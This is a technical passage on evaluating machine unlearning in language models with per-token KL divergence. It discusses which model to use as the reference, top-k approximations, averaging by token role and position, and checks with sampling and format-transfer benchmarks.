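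KL(original ‖ unlearned) = 0.90 · ln(0.90/0.001) + 0.10 · ln(0.05/0.4995) ≈ 5.89

KL(unlearned ‖ original) = 0.001 · ln(0.001/0.90) + 0.999 · ln(0.4995/0.05) ≈ 2.29

If the original model comes first in the KL divergence, the right town has a weight of 0.90, and the divergence grows without limit as the unlearned model's probability for that town approaches zero. If the unlearned model comes first, the right town has almost no weight, and the divergence comes from the alternatives, which are about ten times as likely as before. It can't exceed ln 10, or about 2.30, as long as the unlearned model splits its probability evenly between the alternatives.

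*Unlearning What Matters* (2026) puts the original model first in the KL divergence of its retain loss because that order penalises the updated model for giving a low probability to tokens the original model was confident of. This is sensible for protecting knowledge but less obviously useful for measuring forgetting. Even a retrained model would sometimes guess the right town, so it matters little if the measure barely registers a fall in that town's probability from 0.10 to 0.001.

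Putting the unlearned model first matches the order in Qi and colleagues' safety-training curves, which makes the shapes easier to compare. However, this order can inflate the first token's KL if the original model almost never begins an answer to such a question with "I". If the original model gives "I" a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.05, and "She" 0.9499, D_1 rises from 2.46 to 8.05. The first token's share of the deeper model's total then rises from 57% to 82%, although the model has forgotten just as much. With the original model first, D_1 would be 2.80 and the share about 61%. So the unlearned-first order can make a model that refuses look shallower than it is. Both orders come from the same two passes through the text, so there is little reason to publish only one.

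Another option is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a training loss because it is symmetric and bounded. Its maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69. At the town, it is 0.37 for the deeper model and 0.52 for the model at 0.001, whichever distribution comes first. At the opening, making "I" rarer in the original model raises it only from 0.46 to 0.56, whereas D_1 more than tripled. But it compresses large differences, doesn't add up over positions as simply as KL does, and can't be compared with published KL values.

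### The original or the retrained model as reference

Comparison with the original model measures how much unlearning has changed the predictions, but not whether the new predictions are the right ones. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) calls evaluation "trivial" when there is a model retrained without the forgotten data, since one can then compare the unlearned model's outputs with the retrained model's directly, for instance by KL divergence. Here, the retrained model's distribution would replace O_t, and the goal would be a small KL divergence.

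Suppose that a retrained model gives 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 at the town. The deeper model matches it exactly, so their divergence is zero, while the shallow model's divergence from it is 1.36. Suppose another unlearned model has learned to name the rival town and gives 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. Its divergence from the original model is 2.46, which looks like better forgetting than the deeper model's 1.76. But its divergence from the retrained model is 0.48, because it gives the rival town a high probability, which a model trained without the data would not have learned to do.

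*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) combines the two references. For any forgetting metric m, it computes

progress = |m(unlearned) − m(original)| / |m(retrained) − m(original)|

and caps the result at 1. With the probability of the right town as m, the shallow model scores 0.10/0.80, or about 0.13, and the deeper model scores 1. This is easier to interpret than a bare KL value. However, the model that names the rival also scores 1, because the cap removes its slight overshoot and the metric ignores where the probability went. The scaled value is most useful alongside the divergence from the retrained model.

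The opening of an answer needs separate treatment. A retrained model may well begin with "She was born in" and then guess the town. An unlearned model trained to refuse will have a high KL divergence from it at the first token, even if both models predict the town with identical probabilities, so divergence at the first token is little evidence of a difference in knowledge.

An evaluator without a retrained model needs a substitute. Xu and colleagues' ideal objective is KL(unlearned ‖ retrained), which they had to approximate. They asked GPT-5.5 to write 50 question-and-answer pairs about made-up facts, and compared the original model's predictions on these with its predictions on 50 pairs about real facts. At the knowledge tokens, the most probable token had an average probability of 0.68 for the real facts and 0.25 for the made-up ones.

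This gives a rough picture of how the model behaves when it doesn't know something, which can help an evaluator judge whether the unlearned model's predictions are about as spread out as they should be. It can't be used to compute KL, because it doesn't supply a reference distribution for any particular question.

### The whole vocabulary or the top k

An evaluator with access to both models can compute the KL at each position by summing over the whole vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens in Xu and colleagues' experiments, and keep only the resulting number. Storage becomes a problem only if the original model's distributions must be saved for later, since one position takes about 256 kilobytes at two bytes per probability. Hu and colleagues save these distributions in advance for SHRED and train with a KL over the top k tokens.

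In a measurement, the handling of the remaining tokens can matter more than the value of k. Take the deeper model at the town and keep only the original model's most probable token:

- Dropping everything else leaves 0.10 · ln(0.10/0.90) ≈ −0.22, which isn't a valid divergence.
- Rescaling the kept probabilities to sum to 1 gives 0, as if nothing had changed.
- Keeping the rest as one combined outcome gives 1.76, the full value in this case.

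Combining tokens never increases a KL divergence, so the last approach gives a lower bound. The kept tokens should include the top k of both models. If they come only from the original model, a token that unlearning made likely, such as "I", may end up in the remainder.

A small k is also least accurate when unlearning has worked well, because the better a model imitates ignorance, the more of its probability lies outside the top k. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, the top five tokens held 89% of the probability for real facts but only 51% for invented ones. Xu and colleagues use a top-k approximation for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and prove a bound on its error assuming that nearly all the probability is in the top k. They find that a moderate k satisfies this assumption for the original and unlearned models they examined. With five tokens and half the probability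 outside them, though, the bound would be about 7 nats, while the average entropy for the invented facts was only 3.96.

Text can be generated with truncated sampling, but the KL calculation needs the untruncated distributions. Qi and colleagues, for example, generated text at a temperature of 0.9 with top-p sampling at 0.6, which discards all but the most probable tokens. If truncation gives a token zero probability in the original model's distribution but not in the unlearned model's, D_t is infinite.

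### Answers of unequal length

Step 4 averages D_t at each position over all the answers. Two problems come up as soon as the answers differ in length.

Fewer answers reach the later token positions. If 400 answers have a fifth token and only 30 have a fortieth, the end of the curve is based only on the 30 longest answers, which may concern different kinds of facts from the shorter ones. The plot should show how many answers contribute to each point.

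The other problem is that the fact doesn't always come at the same position. This is worse, because it can make deep unlearning look shallow. Suppose ten answers name their towns at ten different positions, all the answers are long enough to cover those positions, and a model has D_t = 1.76 at every town and 0.02 at every filler word. At each of the ten positions, one answer contributes 1.76 and nine contribute 0.02, so the average is 0.19. Although this model has changed every fact, its curve starts at 2.46, drops to 0.19 and stays there, as one would expect from a shallow model with a little general drift.

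Averages over whole answers have the same weakness. *ReLearn* (2025) similarly criticizes perplexity, a standard score based on average token probability, because a few very probable tokens can mask problems elsewhere. Knowledge tokens are rare enough for this to matter. Xu and colleagues found that they made up 9.3% of the tokens in the original model's replies to forget-set questions in RWKU, and 15.0% in MUSE.

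The remedy is to average KL by each token's role as well as its position, with separate averages for opening tokens, filler and knowledge tokens. This requires marking the knowledge tokens. Xu and colleagues used dictionary matching to find them in 300 question-and-answer pairs about Stephen King. Lee and colleagues scored only the words that name the fact.

Names that span several tokens complicate the measurement. Once a model is given "Stephen" in an answer about the novelist, "King" is easy to predict, and may remain so after unlearning. Lee and colleagues average over all the tokens of a name, which gives long and short names equal weight but mixes the hard first token with the easy later ones. Xu and colleagues instead define what should be forgotten by the distribution at the first knowledge token, where the model commits to an answer. A measure of depth should report the KL at that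 token separately.

Error bars should come from resampling questions rather than tokens, because the tokens within an answer depend on each other. Treating them as independent would make the averages look more certain than they are.

### Repeating the measurement on retain-set text

Any further training shifts a model's predictions a little, and D_t on the retain set measures how much of the change is unrelated to the forget set. If D_1 is 2.46 there too, the model has learned to refuse everything. If D_t averages 0.04 at birthplaces in the retain set, the shallow model's 0.04 at the forgotten town is only the background shift from training. If it averages 1.5, most of the deeper model's 1.76 is probably general damage.

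The comparison should pair knowledge tokens with knowledge tokens and openings with openings. Names and dates are usually harder to predict than filler, so almost any training may shift the model's predictions for them more. Xu and colleagues compared knowledge tokens with ordinary ones inside the answers about Stephen King. This can show that predictions changed more for names than for filler, but not that the model's knowledge of King changed more than its knowledge of other writers.

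The retain-set examples should also be new to the model. The KL retain loss that Ren and colleagues describe sums D_t, which is KL(updated ‖ original), over the positions of each retain-set answer. Unlearning with this loss trains the model to keep D_t small on the retain examples it uses, so a low value on those examples is expected and may not carry over to similar questions.

Including text unrelated to either set also helps. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) compares original and unlearned models on hazardous-knowledge questions from WMDP and on general-knowledge questions from the exam benchmark MMLU. It reports the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the entropy, the total probability of the top k tokens and the highest single probability. The last three measures show whether a distribution became flatter or concentrated on a new token, which the divergence alone can't show.

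### What to report

Published descriptions often leave out something needed to repeat the measurement. Xu and colleagues give the number of question-and-answer pairs, the way they found the knowledge tokens and the statistical test, but for the KL values themselves they don't state which model came first. Their training objective puts the unlearned model first, so a reader can guess the order but can't be sure of it. Someone repeating a measurement needs to know:

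- the exact versions of both models, the unlearning settings and the random seed;
- the questions, including any system prompt and chat formatting, and the text of the scored answers, with a note of who or what wrote them;
- the order of the models in the KL divergence and the base of the logarithm;
- whether the sum covers the whole vocabulary, and if not, the value of k and the handling of the remaining tokens;
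- how many tokens count as the opening, and how the knowledge tokens were found;
- how the averages were formed, with the number of answers and the spread at each position;
- the same figures for retain-set text, and the probability that each model gives to the true token at the position of the fact.

Per-token KL is also harder to measure without access to the weights. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) warns that OpenAI's hosted models don't return identical per-token log-probabilities for the same input, even at temperature zero with a fixed seed. The warning is about a model used to grade answers, but the same variation in a hosted model under test would make differences of 0.02 or 0.04 hard to trust. If an interface returns only the most probable tokens, it is also impossible to compute the full KL sum over the vocabulary.

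### Is there a threshold for "shallow"?

There is no agreed threshold for how many opening tokens to count or how much KL divergence must fall in them. Qi and colleagues set no cut-off for their KL curves. In a separate experiment on protecting safety training from later fine-tuning, they constrained the first five tokens more tightly than the rest, but they chose that number for a training loss, not for classifying models.

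Two figures in the unlearning literature could be mistaken for a per-token KL threshold. Lee and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.05 to select layers. They count a layer as carrying a fact if replacing its output with the retrained model's lowers the fact's log-probability by more than 0.05. *PrivUn* (2026) has a "forgetting score" based on the divergence between two models' outputs and also describes shallow forgetting. It uses that term for personal data that no longer appears in the output but can be recovered by fine-tuning, regardless of position in the reply.

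A cut-off on the first token's share of the total KL would be a poor test of depth. A rule that called a model shallow when the first token accounted for more than half of the total would mislabel the deeper model in the worked example, which has lost the fact. A fixed cut-off on D_t at the knowledge token would be better, but how much D_t can rise there depends on how certain the original model was.

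If a retrained model exists, its divergence from the original model at the same token provides a scale for comparison. Here the shallow model's divergence is 0.04, compared with 1.76 for the retrained model. If there is no retrained model, an evaluator can train a copy of the original on the retain set alone, for the same number of steps as the unlearning run, and compare D_t at the forgotten facts. If D_t is no larger for the unlearned model than for the copy, the measurement gives no evidence that unlearning reached the facts.

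## What KL measurements show in unlearned models, and how they mislead

Nobody appears to have published a curve of KL divergence by token position for an ordinary unlearned model, measured on the answers it was supposed to forget. Qi and colleagues plotted such curves for safety-trained models, but a literature search, which also tried the phrase "shallow optimization", found none for unlearning. Predictions based on the loss functions, such as that refusal tuning is shallow and that gradient ascent reaches the later tokens, therefore still lack their most direct test.

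Existing KL measurements mainly compare tokens that state a fact with tokens that don't. They show that unlearning changes the model's predictions for some tokens much more than for others. They are also easy to misread, because KL can be the same whether the model has forgotten a fact, learned a wrong one or lost the ability to write.

### Knowledge tokens and ordinary tokens

The most relevant measurement comes from Xu and colleagues, who took 300 question-and-answer pairs about Stephen King from RWKU and compared the original model's next-token distributions with those of two unlearned models. They made one with RULE, which tunes the model to refuse and then rewards refusals. They made the other with KARU, their own method, which penalises knowledge tokens individually. The average KL from the original model was:

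| | Ordinary tokens | Knowledge tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RULE | 0.246 | 0.770 |
| KARU | 0.219 | 1.133 |

Under RULE, predictions moved about three times as far at the knowledge tokens as at other tokens, and under KARU about five times as far. For RULE, a paired t-test on the 300 samples gave p < 0.001, so chance is a poor explanation of the difference.

A two-outcome calculation shows roughly how large these KL values are. It assumes a token had a probability of 0.9 in the original model, groups all other tokens together, and computes KL(unlearned ‖ original). A KL of 0.246 then means the token's probability fell to about 0.64, 0.770 means about 0.39, and 1.133 means about 0.27. Real tokens vary a great deal around these averages. Still, the ordinary tokens clearly changed too, and many facts could have survived even with an average of 0.770.

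The entropy results are similar. RULE raised entropy by 0.405 at the knowledge tokens and by 0.093 elsewhere. The original model's entropy averaged 1.42 on the real facts that Xu and colleagues tested and 3.96 on the made-up ones. If the questions about King started from a similar level, the increase at the knowledge tokens was only about 16% of the gap between a fact the model knows and one it never learned. Part of the shortfall may be harmless, because a model also has low entropy when it refuses or confidently names the wrong book.

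Even RULE's 0.770 is higher than one would expect from a reward that on average gives the title no gradient. The published KL figures are for RULE as a whole, so we can't tell from them whether refusal tuning or the reinforcement learning after it caused the change.

KARU produced a larger shift than RULE at the knowledge tokens and also forgot better on a separate test. When both methods used the GRPO algorithm, overlap with the correct answers on fill-in-the-blank items was 32.7 under RULE and 22.5 under KARU, while their scores on retained knowledge were almost equal, at 71.9 and 71.1. This gives some support for using KL at knowledge tokens as a sign of forgetting, but two methods can't establish a relationship. KARU's training also flattens the distribution at those tokens, so a large KL there is close to what the training optimises.

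### Content and position

For these results, Xu and colleagues sorted tokens by whether they state a fact and averaged within each group. Shallow unlearning is a claim about how forgetting varies with distance from the start of the reply, and the paper has no breakdown by that distance.

The ordinary tokens include most of the opening words, and their average KL of 0.246 fits almost any pattern across positions. In an answer with ten ordinary tokens, the average would be 0.246 if each had a KL of 0.246, or if the first had a KL of 2.46 and the other nine had zero, which would be an extreme opening effect.

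The knowledge-token average is better evidence against shallow unlearning only if the knowledge tokens come late in the sentence, as facts tend to. Xu and colleagues illustrate their result with the context "was born in", after which unlearning disrupts the prediction of "Stephen". The example is garbled, since Stephen is not a place, but it suggests that their dictionary of knowledge terms included King's own name. Many answers about King begin with his name, so their first token would count as a knowledge token. A model trained to begin with "I" would show a large KL there even if it had forgotten nothing.

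If a fifth of the knowledge tokens were opening words with a KL of 2.46, the other four fifths would average only 0.35 given the overall figure of 0.770, not far above the 0.246 at ordinary tokens. If none of the knowledge tokens were opening words, the whole 0.770 would come from later in the answers, and RULE's forgetting would clearly reach deeper than the loss-based argument suggested. A breakdown into four groups (opening and later, knowledge and ordinary) would show which case holds, and it needs no new model runs.

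The change is concentrated at the facts only when measured per token. Most of the total KL still comes from the other words because there are so many of them. If knowledge tokens are as rare in the answers about King as in the original model's RWKU replies generally (9.3%), they account for about 24% of the total KL under RULE and 35% under KARU.

Xu and colleagues do report one finding about position, though it concerns position within a name. The shift is concentrated on the first token of each knowledge span, and later tokens are largely unaffected. This looks like shallow unlearning on a small scale, because a model given "Stephen" still continues with "King". Whether that counts as a failure to forget depends on what a model without the knowledge would do.

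### Models that do not write from left to right

A second set of measurements comes from masked diffusion language models such as LLaDA and Dream. These models start with a reply that is all blanks and fill it in over several steps, in no fixed order. The end of a sentence can appear before the beginning, so the first word doesn't influence the rest as it does in a left-to-right model. Measurements on them therefore can't show that unlearning is confined to the opening tokens in the sense that applies to a left-to-right model.

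Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, divided the tokens of TOFU answers into three categories. In-context tokens repeat something from the question, such as an author's name. Structural tokens are function words and stock phrasing. Stored-knowledge tokens complete the fact from what the model has learned. They then measured KL before and after unlearning with their own method, masked diffusion unlearning (MDU):

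| Kind of token | Before | After | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | 5.20 | 5.01 | −3.8% |
| Structural | 2.42 | 2.45 | +1.4% |
| Stored-knowledge | 2.67 | 2.12 | −20.6% |

These values can't be compared with those for RULE and KARU because the reference distribution is different. Lee, Jeong and colleagues compare the model's prediction given the question with the original model's prediction when the question is blanked out and only the visible part of the answer remains. The KL therefore measures how much the question influences the prediction. Forgetting should reduce this KL but increase the KL from the original model's normal prediction.

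With that reversal, the result agrees with the one for King that unlearning affected facts more than phrasing. Some fall in KL was expected, since MDU trains the model to reduce it. It is more informative that KL fell mostly in one category, even though the loss covered all three alike. Even so, about four fifths of the question's influence on the stored-knowledge tokens remained.

The averages also separate the categories less clearly than the motivating example from Lee, Jeong and colleagues. In that example, structural tokens have a consistently low KL and the stored-knowledge tokens stand out. Over the whole forget set, the averages for the two categories started close together, at 2.42 and 2.67.

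*Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* points out a fault in MDU's reference. MDU blanks a random part of the answer, and the reference model still receives the rest, even when the question is hidden. One TOFU answer reads "The author's full name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa". If only "Hsiao" is blank, the reference model may recover it from "Yun-Hwa". A low KL at "Hsiao" could then mean that both distributions contain the fact. The paper's remedy is to blank the whole answer for the reference model.

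Another reason for caution is that *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* failed to reproduce one of MDU's results. On TOFU with Dream, Lee, Jeong and colleagues reported an overlap of 0.903 with the correct answers on the retain set at one setting, but a rerun of their official code at the same setting gave 0.394. The gap doesn't prove the original figures wrong, because the released code was incomplete and the paper reporting the rerun proposes a competing method. Still, the KL values for token categories rest on a training run that nobody else has been able to reproduce.

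### When a high KL is damage

A model that produces nonsense has a high KL from the original on almost any text. Zhang and colleagues made this point in 2024 by tracking the forget KL, the divergence from the original model on the forget set, while unlearning 10% of TOFU. It grew explosively under gradient ascent, but much more slowly under NPO, where it settled at a moderate level. NPO's answers were fluent but wrong, while gradient ascent tended toward gibberish, so they concluded that a larger forget KL isn't necessarily better and that unlearning methods probably shouldn't maximise it, though some earlier work had done so.

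They also proved how fast the weights move away from their starting point in logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. Under gradient ascent, the distance grows in proportion to the number of training steps, while under NPO it grows with the logarithm of that number. Training for ten times as many steps therefore moves the weights ten times as far under gradient ascent, but under NPO it adds only a roughly constant distance once training is well under way.

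Logarithmic growth never stops, so NPO's moderate level may partly reflect when training ended. Lee, Jeong and colleagues tracked KL from the starting model in their masked diffusion experiments and found that it kept rising under both gradient ascent and NPO without levelling off. After NPO on RWKU, one of their models answered a question about the lead actor of *Enter the Dragon* with fragments such as "persever" and "accol". Its score on related knowledge that it should have kept fell from 0.551 to 0.252. When *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* retuned NPO for the same benchmark and model, that score fell only from 0.535 to 0.463. The damage from NPO evidently depends on the settings as well as the method.

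The control is the same measurement at knowledge tokens in retain-set answers. Xu and colleagues found that retained examples lost the most accuracy when their internal representations were closest to the forget set, so a test on distant topics could miss most of the damage. For King, facts about other novelists are a better comparison.

The measurements on King lack this control. On RWKU's questions about people and topics close to the one to be forgotten, overlap with the correct answers fell from 87.6 in the original model to 71.9 after RULE with GRPO. Some of the KL at King's knowledge tokens may therefore reflect a broader loss of knowledge.

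However, a high KL on retained text can reflect useful learning rather than damage. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, studied unlearned models that their owners later fine-tune. They gave an unlearned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ten steps of ordinary training, with no additional defence against relearning, and measured the KL between its predictions and those of its earlier state on retain-set text. The KL rose as the model learned. When they took a step that pulled its predictions back toward the earlier state, the model got worse at a new task, so at least some of the change had been useful.

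Their remedy is to give the reference model the same training update before comparing. In their experiments the reference is an unlearned model, but the same approach applies when the reference is the original model. The retain loss alone can shift a model's predictions, so a copy of the original trained only on the retain set can serve as the reference for both retained text and forgotten facts. Any KL that remains on retained text then comes from the forget loss and, to some extent, from randomness in training. Comparing this copy with a second one trained with another random seed shows how large the random part is.

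A high KL divergence doesn't show whether a change is harmful. If the unlearned model wrote novelists' biographies in a new style, KL would be high even with every fact intact. Checking the probability of the correct book title and reading the model's output will usually settle the question faster than computing another divergence.

### When a low KL late in the answer is correct

Most words in a forgotten answer don't depend on the forgotten fact. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how many of these words a model can predict without knowing the fact. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU without the 5% of authors to be forgotten, which gives the benchmark's usual stand-in for a retrained model. When they fed this model the forget-set answers with teacher forcing, its most probable token was correct 61% of the time.

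On roughly three tokens in five, a perfectly unlearned model should make the same top prediction as the original model, so a model can keep those predictions without having retained anything it should have lost. Many of the remaining tokens don't carry facts either. TOFU's original model has learned the exact wording of its training answers, while the stand-in for a perfectly unlearned model can easily guess "famous" where the text has "renowned".

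A low KL can mislead most clearly on the later parts of names. Suppose a model should forget that Stephen King wrote a certain novel. When asked who wrote it, the original model gives "King" a probability of 0.99 after "Stephen". A model that never knew the author might still give it 0.90, because the two words so often occur together. If we count only two outcomes, "King" and anything else, that model's KL from the original is 0.14. An unlearned model with the same KL at "King" would therefore be behaving as it should.

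The finding that unlearning leaves the later tokens of a name largely unaffected isn't evidence of shallow unlearning, because a model retrained without the forgotten data could also predict those tokens from the earlier ones. A low KL would be worrying at "Carrie" after "Stephen King's first published novel is", because a model that doesn't know the title couldn't infer it from the preceding words. KL might be low in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what the retrained model would predict.

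Plotting the retrained model's KL from the original model on the same answers separates the two cases. Where the retrained model's KL is high and the unlearned model's is low, the unlearned model has probably kept the fact.

The 61% figure can't replace the retrained model's curve, because two models can agree on the most probable token and still have quite different distributions. For example, if there are only two possible tokens, the original model might give one of them 0.99 and the retrained model might give it 0.60. Both rank that token first, yet the retrained model's KL from the original is about 1.2. Unlearning may therefore need to make the model less certain about some filler that looks safe to leave alone, particularly where the original model had memorised the wording.

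Without a retrained model, an evaluator can remove the question and check whether the original model still predicts the token from the preceding words of the answer. For example, it will probably still predict "King" after "Stephen". Lee, Jeong and colleagues similarly blanked the question for a masked diffusion model. Given only "The author's full name is", the model filled in an unrelated name, Rizvi Alvi, so the name it was supposed to forget did depend on the question.

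Removing the question doesn't help when the answer repeats its content. The original model will supply "Carrie" after "Stephen King's first published novel is" with or without the question, because those words already identify the book. The evaluator can instead replace King with an invented novelist in both the question and the answer. "Published" should still be easy to predict after "first", but the model should no longer favor any particular title. This separates most of the filler from the facts, though it isn't equivalent to retraining, because a model may treat an unfamiliar name differently from a familiar one whose books it has forgotten.

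### When an average hides the token that matters

A single average over all the tokens would have made RULE and KARU look almost identical. With knowledge tokens again at 9.3% of the total, the averages from Xu and colleagues combine as follows:

RULE: 0.093 × 0.770 + 0.907 × 0.246 ≈ 0.295

KARU: 0.093 × 1.133 + 0.907 × 0.219 ≈ 0.304

The difference is 3%, although KARU's KL at the knowledge tokens is 47% higher. The small reduction at ordinary tokens cancels most of the increase at knowledge tokens because ordinary tokens are about ten times as common.

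Averaging only over the knowledge tokens is much better, but it can hide the same problem on a smaller scale. An average of 0.770 could mean that every fact changed by about that much, or that a third of the facts changed by 2.31 and the rest not at all. Someone who asked for a particular fact to be deleted would care whether it was in that third. In names of several tokens, the unaffected later tokens also lower the average. If they make up half of the knowledge tokens and have a KL near zero, the first tokens must average about 1.54.

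The LLaDA experiment in *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* produced such a split, measured in probabilities rather than KL. With MDU's order of the KL divergence, the average probability of the true token fell from 0.960 to 0.552, but 35.5% of tokens still had a probability above 0.9. The remaining tokens must have averaged 0.36 or less, so it would be wrong to read the overall average as moderate forgetting across all tokens.

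Unlearning can also garble a model's wording but leave the fact intact, which is the reverse of shallow unlearning. After training with the MDU recipe, a LLaDA model responded to a question about an author's birthplace with "Ji-Yeon, the of the000, was born.,190, in Seoul, South Korea." The birthplace is correct. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* doesn't give KL values for this reply, but a model that writes this way would almost certainly have a high average KL from the original, even though the tokens that name the birthplace, the only ones that mattered, had changed too little.

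The control is to show the spread across questions at the first knowledge token of each fact. A percentage is often clearer than a mean. For example, an evaluator could report the percentage of facts for which the unlearned model still gives the true token at least half of its original probability, or more than 90% of it. An evaluator should also list the ten facts with the lowest KL among those the original model knew, since these are the most likely to leak.

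Retained knowledge needs to be measured the same way. The KL retain loss of Maini and colleagues averages the per-token KL over each retain-set text, so a long answer can have a low loss even if unlearning has damaged the model's knowledge of the one date or name in it. If evaluators reuse this average to check for damage, the surrounding words will mask a lost fact about another novelist, just as they mask an unforgotten fact about King.

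### Distance from the original and closeness to the retrained model

A model can move far from the original without getting closer to the retrained model, as gradient ascent did on TOFU. Zhang and colleagues measured forget quality, which compares the unlearned model with one trained only on the retain set. They scored each model on every question by contrasting the probabilities of right and wrong answers. Forget quality is the probability, from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if both sets of scores came from the same distribution. They treated a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. When gradient ascent was used to unlearn 10% of the authors, forget quality rose at first, peaked below 0.05 and then fell to a tiny fraction of that. Over the same run, the model's KL from the original grew very rapidly, which a reader with only the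 KL curve would have taken for steady progress.

Zhang and colleagues could measure KL from a retrained model directly in a small synthetic classification task, where retraining takes almost no compute. On the forget data, this KL was about 1.70 before unlearning, and nearly every method brought it below 0.005 within 1,200 steps. With gradient ascent, though, KL from the retrained model kept growing on the retain data. Measuring KL from the retrained model on both datasets makes this failure obvious while it is happening.

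Zhang and colleagues also found that pulling the model back toward its old behaviour on retained data can bring it closer to the retrained one. When they combined NPO with a retain loss, forget quality improved as the weight of the retain loss rose from 0 to 2, then declined as the weight rose further to 5. They suggest that the retain loss preserves sentence templates while NPO removes particular facts. This conjecture fits the evidence that a retrained model can still predict most of a forgotten answer's wording. If it is right, the best unlearned model would have a low KL from the original at filler words and a high KL at facts, and its total KL would be lower than that of many worse models.

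Forget quality is hard to compare across forget sets of different sizes because it is a p-value, and p-values shrink as the number of questions grows, even if the difference between the models stays the same. Kim and colleagues report that NPO on Llama-3.1-8B had a forget quality of 0.81 when it had to forget 1% of TOFU, 0.24 at 5% and 0.00 at 10%. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of scaling up to larger forget sets, which is probably part of the cause, but the number of questions also rises from 40 in the 1% set to 400 in the 10% set. With every question included, a gap of about 0.30 between the two cumulative distributions would give p = 0.05 in the 1% set, but a gap of about 0.10 would be enough in the 10% set, so a gap of 0.2 would pass at 1% and fail at 10%.

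KL from the retrained model doesn't systematically change with the number of questions, so it measures distance better than the p-value, which is useful mainly for judging whether a difference could be noise. When the two disagree, KL should count for more, because a statistically detectable difference from retraining may be too small to matter in practice, and a test on a small forget set may miss a serious one.

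For knowledge acquired in pretraining, such as King's bibliography, the retrained model usually doesn't exist. In one workaround, modeled on TOFU, the evaluator fine-tunes the model before unlearning on invented facts in the same format as the real ones, and gives a copy the same fine-tuning without those facts. The unlearning run must then remove both the real and the invented facts, and the copy serves as the retrained model for the invented ones. If the unlearned model's predictions on the invented facts are far from the copy's, there is little reason to trust its high KL on the real ones. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a fact learned in a few epochs of fine-tuning may be easier to remove than one repeated across years of web text.

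## Checking the KL result with other tests

Per-token KL compares two models on a fixed text in a fixed format, with the weights as unlearning left them. A high value at the knowledge token means that unlearning reached past the opening tokens on that text. The same model might still give the fact when asked differently or after a little more training, so other tests check for this. The results below all come from unlearned models, but none of the studies measured KL by token position. It is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one, that a model can pass the token-depth test and fail these other tests.

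### The fact after a correct start

The check that takes the least extra computation is the probability of the knowledge token after the true start of the answer, which is already computed when measuring KL. Unlike KL, this probability shows whether the fact became more or less likely.

The test is more useful when the evaluator varies the start of the answer. TOFU's training data have only one wording for each answer, and the unlearning run may have trained on that wording. Suppose the probability of the fact is 0.1 after the start of the training sentence and 0.7 after the start of a paraphrase. The model has then unlearned the sentence but kept the fact, even though the unlearning would look deep in a KL profile on the training sentence. If the probability is close to the original model's, the model still has the fact and no other test is needed, but a low probability does not settle whether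 the fact is gone.

### Repeated sampling

In the invented example of shallow unlearning, the model starts with "Stephen" 1% of the time and then names "Carrie" 90% of the time. Only 0.9% of its replies contain the title, so a single reply will almost certainly look like forgetting. In n independent replies, the chance of at least one correct answer is

1 − (1 − 0.009)^n

which is about 60% for 100 replies and 99% for 500.

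But a correct answer somewhere in a large sample doesn't prove that the model kept the fact. A retrained model that attempts an answer 95% of the time and guesses "Carrie" in 5% of its attempts is 99% likely to name the title at least once in 100 replies. By that test, it would look more likely to have kept the fact than the shallow model. The better measure is the share of attempted answers that are correct, which is 90% for the shallow model and 5% for the retrained one. Sampling estimates this share across the wordings the model produces, while teacher forcing covers only the wordings the evaluator supplies.

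The drawback of sampling is that it takes many replies. If the model attempts an answer 1% of the time, 1,000 replies yield about ten attempts. Finding no correct answer in 100 replies rules out only leak rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence. Truncated sampling can also invalidate the test, because a setting that discards improbable tokens will remove "Stephen", which has a probability of 0.01, and make the model look safe.

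### The same fact in another format

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tested whether forgetting carries over between formats. Their benchmark, ORT, covers 200 famous people and has two pairs of question types. One pair is plain questions and questions that require the answer letter by letter. The other is fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice items. The two types in each pair cover the same facts and differ only in format.

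The table gives the percentage by which unlearning lowered the probability of the correct answer in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The figures in brackets are for knowledge the model should have kept.

| | Plain question | Spelled-out answer | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42 (8) | 15 (4) | 49 (21) | 20 (8) |
| NPO | 47 (6) | 17 (5) | 53 (21) | 20 (7) |
| Refusal tuning | 58 (48) | 19 (14) | 34 (29) | 6 (5) |
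| DPO | 49 (33) | 12 (6) | 27 (20) | 4 (1) |
| ROCR | 71 (3) | 29 (2) | 60 (8) | 24 (3) |

Refusal tuning and DPO, which both trained on questions and answers, did best on plain questions. But refusal tuning lowered the probability of answers it should have kept almost as much as that of answers it should have removed, and on multiple choice it had almost no effect specific to the forget set. One would expect both results if the model had mostly learned to begin its answers to questions with a refusal.

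Gradient ascent and NPO were trained on running text about each person, and their effect carried over between plain questions and fill-in-the-blank questions. It weakened when the answer required different tokens, such as single letters or an option label. Ye and colleagues suspect that these methods suppress the tokens they saw in training and leave the knowledge in place. KL at the knowledge token can't detect this, because it measures the same tokens that training suppressed.

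The multiple-choice column somewhat overstates how badly unlearning failed, because random guessing among four options would still pick the right label 25% of the time. Gradient ascent lowered the probability of the right label from 71.5% to 57.2%, about 31% of the way to 25%, and refusal tuning lowered it about 9% of the way.

The retain set is an essential control, because without it a general loss of ability can look like successful unlearning. On Mistral-7B, NPO cut the probability of spelled-out answers by 80% on the forget set but also by 72% on the retain set, so the model had largely lost the ability to spell out answers.

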